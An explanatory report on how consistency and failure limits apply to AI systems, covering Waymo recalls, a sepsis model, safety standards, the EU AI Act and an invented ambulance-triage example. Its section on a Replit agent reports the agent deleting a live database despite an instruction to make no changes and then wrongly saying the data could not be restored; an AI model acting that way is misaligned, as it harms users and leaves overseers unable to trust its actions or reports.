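In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

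All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the fault. Waymo released the software widely in mid-September, recorded the first known incident on 22 September, and finished installing a correction on 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, but no car hit anyone, so the fault added nothing to the crash rates. Outsiders helped expose the fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening an investigation, and KSAT (2025), a Texas television station, reported a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 incidents.

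The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

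Requests for human help caused a different failure on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals, sometimes in the middle of the intersection, and blocked streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service.

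Asking for confirmation was a cautious choice for each car, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller power cuts. The risk came from thousands of similar decisions at the same time. An ambulance service whose system passes unclear calls to a nurse could have the same problem during a heatwave. Testing one call at a time would not reveal it, so the service would also need to test how many escalated calls its staff can answer in an hour.

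Waymo has since recalled its fleet for other shared faults. In May 2026, it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 that might enter construction zones on freeways. Such faults also weaken the confidence intervals' assumption that crashes are independent.

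### Medical AI

The American software company Epic sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The version in wide use around 2020 was a fixed formula, so the same patient data always produced the same score (a flip rate of zero). Records show that its performance still differed between hospitals and changed over time.

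*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The probability that it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without was 63%. Guessing would give 50%, and the developer had reported 76% to 83%. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that this probability ranged from 55% to 73%.

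The model's behaviour also drifted when the mix of patients changed. In spring 2020, as Covid-19 spread, 24 American hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before but 43% more sepsis alerts a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Many Covid patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful, but nurses had to respond to all of them. A hospital that had set a limit on alerts per patient would have noticed the change within days, but repeatedly running the model on old records would not have revealed it.

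Recalls give a rougher picture of medical AI as a whole. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A device is recalled only after somebody notices a fault, so one with no recalls may be safe, little used or poorly monitored.

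### An agent that broke an explicit instruction

Some of the evidence from service comes from single incidents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agents use in development from live ones.

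One such case can disprove a claim that something never happens. This one showed that a written instruction did not reliably stop the agent and that the agent had the access it needed to do the damage. That was enough to justify changing its access, whatever the failure rate.

A single case can't establish how often the agent deletes databases. Lemkin's report would look the same whether the agent did so in one project in 100 or one in 10 million, and people rarely publicise projects where nothing goes wrong. The case also doesn't show whether the agent was inconsistent. To find out, Replit would have to restore the conversation, the files and the database as they were just before the deletion, and run the agent from that point many times.

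### Weaknesses of field records

Missing reports can bias a comparison in either direction. Driverless cars record even slight contact, and US rules require their operators to report crashes, while human drivers leave more than half of theirs unreported. Simple counts therefore make the cars look worse than they are. Hospital software and office agents probably look better than they are, because their errors are recorded only if someone recognises and reports them.

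A rate also needs a measure of use that covers the same operations as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, close to its figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the incidents come from several places and include near misses, while the miles cover only California, and the paper urges caution about the comparison. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to police, but they could not calculate a rate for it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies. This method needs no mileage, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

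Software changes create a harder problem because Waymo's totals combine every version since the service began. Suppose a new release drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes. A release ten times as dangerous would average about 2.2, but would still have an 11% chance of having none. Crash records therefore accumulate too slowly to be used to approve or reject a release. Waymo bases that decision on pre-release tests and a safety case, and describes its crash data as a later check on them.

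People also correct errors before anyone records them. Waymo's crash rates reflect the combined performance of its cars and the remote assistants who give them guidance. In a hospital, if a nurse recognises sepsis that the model missed and saves the patient, a count of deaths will not reveal the model's mistake. A service that plans to reduce its human checks therefore cannot assume that its failure rate will stay the same. It could record every correction and count the decisions that would have caused harm if left uncorrected.

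Lastly, operators choose where and when their systems work. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall, so it doesn't cover driving on ice or the freeway fault behind the June recall. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than people do. An ambulance service's record would be similarly limited if it introduced its system only on daytime calls in one language. A year without a missed cardiac arrest would support keeping the system on those calls, but extending it to nights or a second language would need new evidence.

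## What standards and laws require

Engineers had numerical limits on dangerous failures in safety-critical equipment long before machine learning, but those limits don't cover inconsistency. Some newer AI rules call for consistency but don't set a figure for it.

### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe, such as a control that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a target range for dangerous failures. The ranges use one scale for systems that have to act no more than once a year and another for systems that act more often or continuously.

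| Level | Probability of failing when needed (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Confusing the two scales can change a limit by a factor of thousands. The standard was not written for triage, but suppose an ambulance service receives 10,000 calls about cardiac arrests a year and wants its system for recognising them to meet level 1. On the first scale, the system could miss almost one in ten, or 1,000 a year. But the second scale applies because the calls arrive about once an hour. Its limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one missed arrest in 11 years, which is about 11,000 times as strict.

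The probability of failing when needed also depends on maintenance. A valve control can break unnoticed until a test or an emergency. If such faults appear at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test every T hours, a fault stays hidden for T/2 hours on average, so the probability is about λT/2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) works through an example with the standard's simplified formulas. With one hidden fault in 2 million hours, yearly tests give a probability of about 0.002 (level 2), and monthly tests give about 0.0002 (level 3) for the same device. Testing a language model more often would not make its decisions more reliable, because its mistakes are not hidden faults of this kind.

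Each level applies to one safety function, and engineers choose it according to the harm that the function prevents. If a tank would explode once in ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, the protection must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which requires level 3. The standard does not fix the tolerable risk. Its fifth part, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several methods that engineers can use to choose a level, depending on the industry and the circumstances.

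Regulators also limit how far a company may count on people to reduce risk. In *Control systems*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in 100 at best if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At the typical rate, a nurse who checked a triage system's decisions would catch nine in ten of the cardiac arrests the system missed, if the nurse's mistakes were independent of the system's.

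Failure rates are harder to apply to software, because it does not wear out. It fails whenever it meets conditions its designers got wrong. According to slides from the IEC (2022), safety integrity covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures such as those of software. But engineers calculate a failure rate only for the hardware. For software, the standard lists design and testing techniques and recommends more of them at higher safety integrity levels. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

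### Aircraft and cars

Aviation rules also grade failures by their effects. European and American regulations require that a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane's systems be "extremely improbable", and guidance from both regulators expresses this as a numerical probability.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
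| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of one in a billion came from the record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit applies to each kind of failure. A triage service that used this method would list the ways its system could kill a caller, then divide a total limit among them.

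Companies that make aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard with five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, for catastrophic effects, has 71 objectives, which include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software at any level, partly because nobody can show a rate as low as one in a billion by testing. A language model has no written decision rules to trace, so this kind of evidence does little to show that it is safe.

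ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, grades each hazard from A to D by the severity of the injuries, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver can control it. A hazard gets a D only if it rates worst on all three scales, and one step down on any scale reduces it to a C. The target for random hardware failures that could cause a grade D hazard is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software, the standard specifies development methods but no failure rate. A fully driverless car has no driver to regain control, so driver control cannot lower the grade of its hazards.

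An AI model can change its answer or give a wrong one without having the kind of fault these standards address. ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars, covers systems that are unsafe even though every part works as designed. It requires the developer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply a figure.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that sort emergency calls or set priorities for ambulances as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", but it sets no numerical threshold.

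The duty to perform consistently covers a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over its life. It does not require the system to make the same decision each time it is given the same case. System B, which fails at random, would be about 90% accurate every month. If 90% were an appropriate level of accuracy, System B could satisfy this wording with a flip rate of 18%.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define consistent performance or explain how to measure it. They suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. In their view, some variation is unavoidable and the acceptable amount depends on the context. Any limit would also have to allow for sampling error. For example, if a service checked 400 calls a month and its system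 was always 90% accurate, the measured accuracy would usually fall between 87% and 93%.

Another paragraph of the article, which bears more directly on behavioural variance, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level of robustness is therefore the highest possible. That could be a strict duty, since a provider can nearly always reduce variance further by running the model more times. But they add that the Act allows an acceptable level of residual risk and requires providers to balance its demands against each other. Recital 74 makes the duty depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a flip rate that is acceptable in 2027 might not be in 2030.

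Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. The providers of Systems A and B could both declare 90%. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers should measure accuracy both overall and separately for each group the system is intended to be used on. Separate measurements would help reveal System A's failures if they fell on callers with one dialect, but they would not reveal System B's flip rate.

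These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for emergency-call systems and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their designs change significantly after it. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

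The same regulation moved machinery out of the main regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### The missing European standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard can then presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

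EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the European standards bodies, lists consistency "in how AI systems are developed and maintained" among the standard's benefits. This refers to consistency in the provider's work, so a provider with excellent procedures could still sell a system with a high flip rate. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard enters into force.

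The standards that could define consistent performance are much less advanced. DIN, the German standards body, lists the accuracy standard in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project that began on 4 August 2026, and gives the same date for the robustness standard. The Commission had asked for both by August 2025. A risk management standard reached the public draft stage in May 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary, lists an international specification on functional safety and AI as still in development.

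Even the finished accuracy standard may not contain a general limit. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked for a standard that requires providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics and levels. It asked for tools and metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The request defines accuracy broadly, as the ability to perform the intended task, so the standard could include a measure based on repeated runs, but the request does not require one.

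### Medical devices

Repeatability is an established idea in medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained it in its 2022 guidance on devices that take measurements from medical images. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when conditions such as the scanner, the operator or the hospital change. The FDA asks manufacturers to report the uncertainty of their measurements. The guidance sets no general limit on error, because the acceptable error depends on what a doctor will do with the result.

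To measure an AI system's repeatability, the tester has to decide what to repeat. Software that always gives the same output for the same scan has perfect repeatability if the tester only resubmits the file. If the tester scans the patient again, small differences in position and image noise may change the result. The equivalent test for an ambulance service would be to have an actor report the same emergency twice, since no two real calls have the same transcript.

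The FDA has not finalised its broader guidance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, contains non-binding recommendations and is labelled "Not for Implementation". In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre still planned to issue a final version. An FDA agenda includes it on a lower-priority list.

Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI model in its original application, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The tests set numerical limits that apply only to that device, and the manufacturer must propose them before it has any results from the new version.

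### Aircraft and cars that use AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to regulating behavioural variance directly. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asked applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For an input x, a slightly different input x′ and a model f, the condition can be written as:

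if ‖x − x′‖ < δ, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ < ε

The applicant has to justify δ, the size of the changes to the input, and ε, the largest acceptable change in the output. The condition suits a model that estimates a runway's position from a camera image, because changes in the image and the estimated position are easy to measure. It suits triage less well, because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" differ by one word but should lead to different decisions, while two long descriptions of the same heart attack may have few words in common. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The stability test adds to the older limits on failures, including the limit of one in a billion, which still apply to aircraft that use AI.

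For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adapts existing safety standards to AI. It calls for the developer to derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards and to argue, with evidence, that the system meets them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, is built around a safety case. It lists topics the case must cover and requires the developer to monitor whether its claims hold in service. Neither document sets a failure rate that every system must meet.

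Governments have been more willing to give figures. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. These systems must avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent. For some situations, the regulation's guidance gives figures for that driver's response. When another car cuts in, for example, the model driver perceives the danger, takes another 0.75 seconds to react, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If that would prevent the crash, the system should prevent it too. The requirement therefore applies to each traffic situation, and the regulation sets no acceptable percentage of failures within it.

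The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on existing accident data, but allows manufacturers to use another measure if they can justify it. The limit equals one death in 200 million miles at an average speed of 20 miles per hour and one in 600 million at 60 miles per hour, so it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver, but gives no figure.

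### American guidance on testing AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues voluntary guidance. In early 2026 it invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on using benchmarks to evaluate language models. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues point out that the draft treats the number of runs per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can differ as much as Systems A and B. They also want reports to include the variance between runs of each task, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures were.

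The Princeton study ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal large inconsistencies. If a system decides a case differently on 20% of runs, there is a 67% chance that five runs will include both decisions. If it does so on 1% of runs, the chance is only 5%. A requirement to repeat runs would therefore need to specify the smallest inconsistency the test should be able to detect.

A second submission from the same group, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), does propose figures. It estimates that autonomous systems in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and adds that no agent came close in March 2026. For an ambulance service with a million calls a year, that range would mean 10 to 1,000 failures a year. The figures don't distinguish a missed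 cardiac arrest from an unnecessary ambulance, although the group wants failures reported by severity. The group also asks NIST to match reliability requirements to particular uses, just as integrity levels match them to potential harm.

An organisation can be liable for inconsistent decisions even if no rule limits how much they may vary. The submission describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, a flip rate of 60%. It also cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. But a court looks at one customer's loss after the event, so its ruling does not set a target flip rate for other companies.

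The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Status | Requirement | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard in use | Few dangerous failures | Safety function, per demand or per hour | Yes, by level |
| Aircraft system rules | Binding, with figures in guidance | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable" | Kind of failure, per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| ISO 26262 | Standard in use | Few hazardous hardware failures | Safety goal, per hour | 10⁻⁸ at grade D, none for software |
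| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | "Perform consistently" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the lifecycle | None |
| FDA imaging guidance | Final, non-binding | Report measurement uncertainty | Repeated measurements | None |
| EASA concept paper on AI | Guidance, with rules proposed in 2025 | Stable outputs | Pairs of similar inputs | Applicant justifies one |
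| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Evidence that AI meets safety requirements | Safety requirement | None |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case | Claim in the safety case | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Avoid crashes a careful driver could prevent | Traffic situation | Reaction time and braking |
| EU automated vehicle regulation | In force | No unreasonable risk | Deaths per hour of operation | 10⁻⁷, indicative |
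| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024 | As safe as careful, competent drivers | Not specified | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft in early 2026, voluntary | Choose and report the number of runs | Benchmark question | None |

### Fixed thresholds or safety cases

Regulators and developers who prefer safety cases argue that one number cannot fit every use. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission accepts that a standard cannot always consider each purpose, and asks for a range of options that manufacturers can assess for themselves. A flip rate of 5% might be harmless if every flip is between two kinds of ambulance, but intolerable if every flip is between sending an ambulance and sending none. People also apply fixed numbers to uses they don't suit, as happened with the .70 cut-off for reliability. And developers can meet a limit on the flip rate by making computation deterministic,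 without making callers any safer.

Critics reply that if no threshold is set, developers will choose their own, along with the measure and the test cases. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy measures than others, and they want official guidance on the required level of consistency. Such choices can easily go unexamined, as in the tender-evaluation safety case, which used 5% as a margin in one place and as an absolute limit in another.

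Safety cases have also failed in conventional engineering. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer that has already decided to release an AI system has a similar reason to look for evidence that the system is safe.

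Even a fixed threshold leaves the developer to grade how severe a failure would be, and that grade determines which limit applies. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had graded the unintended activation of a flight-control function as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. The limit for a major failure is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, so the wrong limit applied even though the guidance was strict. An ambulance service could make the same mistake by grading a wrongly queued call as minor because it assumes that a nurse will always phone back in time.

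The dispute over numerical limits matters most where tests can check the number. A service can collect enough cases to test a limit of one in 1,000, so a supplier whose system fails has little excuse for relying on argument instead. At one in a billion, a developer would have to rely on argument whether or not the rule set a number. Developers of conventional software can support that argument with code that engineers have traced and checked, but developers of language models cannot. This is a reason to keep language models out of roles that require one in a billion unless another safeguard can prevent the harm.

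The two approaches can be combined. The EU's regulation on automated vehicles sets a default figure and requires the manufacturer to justify any departure from it. Under the FDA's plans for model updates, the manufacturer proposes the figure and the agency must agree to it before the tests begin. An ambulance service could write either arrangement into its contract with a supplier without waiting for the European accuracy standard.

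## Limits per trait, per decision type and on the worst cases, compared

A service may approve or reject the same system depending on which kind of limit it sets. In an invented example, an ambulance service's AI system sorts a million medical calls a year, of which 20,000 are emergencies. The emergencies divide into 100 recognisable groups of 200. One group is emergencies reported through a text relay by people who are deaf or cannot speak. Their messages are short and often leave out details that the system relies on, so it misses half of these emergencies. It misses none in the other 99 groups, for a total of 100 missed emergencies a year, or 0.5%.

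The service also measures caution as the share of unclear calls that the system passes to a person. The system passes on 96% of unclear calls in 99 groups but only 50% in the relay group. If every group has the same number of unclear calls, the average is 95.5%.

| Limit | System's result | Verdict | Test calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait: average caution of at least 90% | 95.5% | Pass | About 200 unclear calls |
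| Decision type: at most 1% of emergencies missed | 0.5% | Pass | 300 emergencies with no misses |
| Worst cases: at most 1% missed in every group | 50% in the relay group | Fail | 300 per group with no misses, or 30,000 in total |

A limit on how much caution varies between groups might not expose the problem, because 99 of the 100 scores are the same and the standard deviation across groups is only 4.6 points. A minimum score for every group would expose it, but that would be a worst-case limit applied to a trait.

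A 1% limit on the flip rate for emergencies would not catch the problem either. If the system has a 50% chance of missing each relay emergency, two runs will disagree on only 0.5% of all emergencies. If it misses the same 100 emergencies in every run, the flip rate is zero.

### The cost of testing

By the rule of three, 300 emergencies without a miss show with 95% confidence that a system's miss rate is no higher than 1%. The invented system meets that limit but has only a 22% chance of passing such a test. A larger test that allows some misses would be fairer. With 3,000 emergencies and up to 20 misses allowed, this system would pass about 92% of the time, while a system that missed exactly 1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

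The group test is stricter than the limit for each group suggests. A system that passes has handled 300 emergencies in each of 100 groups, or 30,000 in all, without a miss, which would support an overall limit of 1 in 10,000. A system that missed 1 emergency in 1,000 in every group would almost certainly fail, although its miss rate was a tenth of the limit for each group. The service could allow a few misses per group, but it would then need even more calls, and the relay group takes 18 months to produce 300 emergencies.

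Finding a fault as large as the one in the relay group takes far fewer calls. Ten relay emergencies have a 99.9% chance of including at least one miss, so the service could check all 100 groups for faults this large with 1,000 calls. If a group's ten calls include no misses, that rules out only miss rates above about 26%. The service could then spend the rest of its budget on the groups it has most reason to worry about.

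### For and against each limit

If the system were equally cautious everywhere, more relay callers would reach a person even if nobody had thought to test relay calls. Neither of the other limits offers this protection, which is the main reason to want a trait limit. But the invented system is least cautious with the group of callers who most need caution, and research on models' traits gives little reason to expect a disposition to hold in a new setting. A system could also pass every call it was unsure about to a person and still miss emergencies in calls it was wrongly sure about.

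A limit on missed emergencies applies directly to the harm. The service can compare the system's miss rate with its dispatchers' and write the limit into a contract. However, a 1% limit allows 200 misses in 20,000 emergencies, so a system could miss every emergency in the relay group and still comply.

A limit for every group prevents the service from trading one group's safety for a good average. The main objection is that the limit may rule out a system that would save lives. Suppose the service's dispatchers miss 2% of emergencies in every group, or 400 a year in total, and the AI system would miss 100. Rejecting the system would then mean 300 more missed emergencies a year. But all 100 of the system's misses would be among relay callers, who have only four missed emergencies a year with dispatchers, and they could reasonably object to bearing all the risk.

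In this case the service can avoid the choice because relay calls are easy to identify. It can send them all to dispatchers and let the system sort the rest, which would leave about four missed emergencies a year. If relay callers have emergencies as often as other callers, dispatchers would handle 10,000 relay calls a year, or about 27 a day. When a system fails a group limit, a service should therefore first restrict where it uses the system, and reject it only if no workable restriction exists.

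### Choosing the groups

A group limit protects only the groups that someone has listed. Sometimes the groups likely to be affected are known in advance. The EMS1 news report *Tech officer* (2026) describes how Seattle's fire department began using AI on live emergency medical calls in 2023 without addressing concerns in a 2019 memo about bias involving accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called on the department to suspend the system until there is a public evaluation.

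Cases can also be grouped by medical risk. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses overall but in 8% of high-risk cases, so it would pass a 5% limit on the average but fail the same limit on high-risk cases. The 8% represents 4 of 50 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

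Small groups make this kind of uncertainty hard to avoid. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 test cases for *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, covering ten kinds of emergency and including borderline cases and atypical ones with misleading cues. Each kind has five cases on average, and getting all five right rules out only miss rates above about 45%. Groups defined by several characteristics are smaller still. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 75 or having a poor phone line, define 1,024 groups, which would have about 20 emergencies each in a year.

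Some failures fall outside any group a tester would think of. Suppose the 200 risky calls had only an unusual order of symptoms in common, and each of the 100 groups contained two of them. The system would miss about one emergency in each group, or 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit. Yet each of these callers would face the same 50% risk as the relay callers. A limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases, would not depend on named groups, but the service would still need enough of these calls in its test to notice them.

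### Gaming the limit

A supplier that knows how a service will measure its system can improve its scores without making callers safer. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability scores in this way could create a false sense of security. The supplier could raise a caution score by making the system pass almost every call to a person. It could hide the relay failures by persuading the service to merge relay callers with 49 other groups, because 100 misses among 10,000 emergencies is exactly 1%. If the service published its test calls, the supplier could train the system on them.

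A service should also repeat its group tests after a supplier retrains a model. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study how much behaviour varies between systems trained separately from scratch. Such systems can have similar average scores but fail in different ways. On 18 control tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, Hussing and colleagues reduced the differences in behaviour by a factor of up to 100 without lowering performance. Without such a method, retraining might correct the relay calls but create a new failing group, while the overall miss rate stayed at 0.5%. The service would have a better chance of noticing the new group if it kept its test calls secret, replaced them regularly and chose some of the groups to test after the supplier had delivered the new version.

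### Harmless and useful variance

Some cases have several acceptable answers. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT-5.5 chose the reference level of urgency in 77.3% of its responses, and either that level or another acceptable one in 88.7%. A system that alternated evenly between two acceptable levels would have a flip rate of 50% without making a medical error. A safety limit should therefore count only flips between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and clinicians should decide which answers are acceptable before the test. The service might still want a looser limit on the other flips, since callers with the same symptoms could wait different lengths of time.

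Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is useful in a brainstorming tool, and that an agent that tries different routes to a solution may cope better with unexpected obstacles. A triage system could also vary the order of its questions without harm, as long as it reached the same decision.

Unpredictability can also deter cheating. Suppose a customs office can search one container in ten. If it uses a fixed rule, smugglers may learn which containers it never searches and use those without risk. If it chooses at random, every smuggler faces a 10% risk of being caught. Someone who would gain £10,000 by getting through and lose £100,000 by getting caught would then lose an average of £1,000 per attempt (0.9 × £10,000 − 0.1 × £100,000).

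The system should choose at random what to search. Randomness in the verdict helps a cheat who can keep trying, such as a bidder who submits whichever of many drafts scores best. The limit should therefore fix the probability of a search and keep the flip rate low once a search has begun.

### Many copies of one model

Using one model everywhere, known as algorithmic monoculture, removes differences between decision-makers, but it can also repeat the same error everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to examine how this affects the quality of decisions. In the model, two firms each want to hire one person, and they choose in a random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking.

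They prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm may do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither used it. When both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same imperfect list, whereas a separate ranking would have added new information. This loss can occur without any sudden change or unusual conditions.

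*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses a different objection, Creel and Hellman's argument that a shared algorithm may shut the same people out of every opportunity. Creel and Hellman consider this wrong even if those people do not belong to a recognised social group, so their concern also covers failures that a group limit would miss, such as those affecting the 200 callers with an unusual order of symptoms.

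Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They add that a single algorithm can combine information from many algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, averaging the firms' separate estimates into one shared ranking produced the best hires. Separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did somewhat worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

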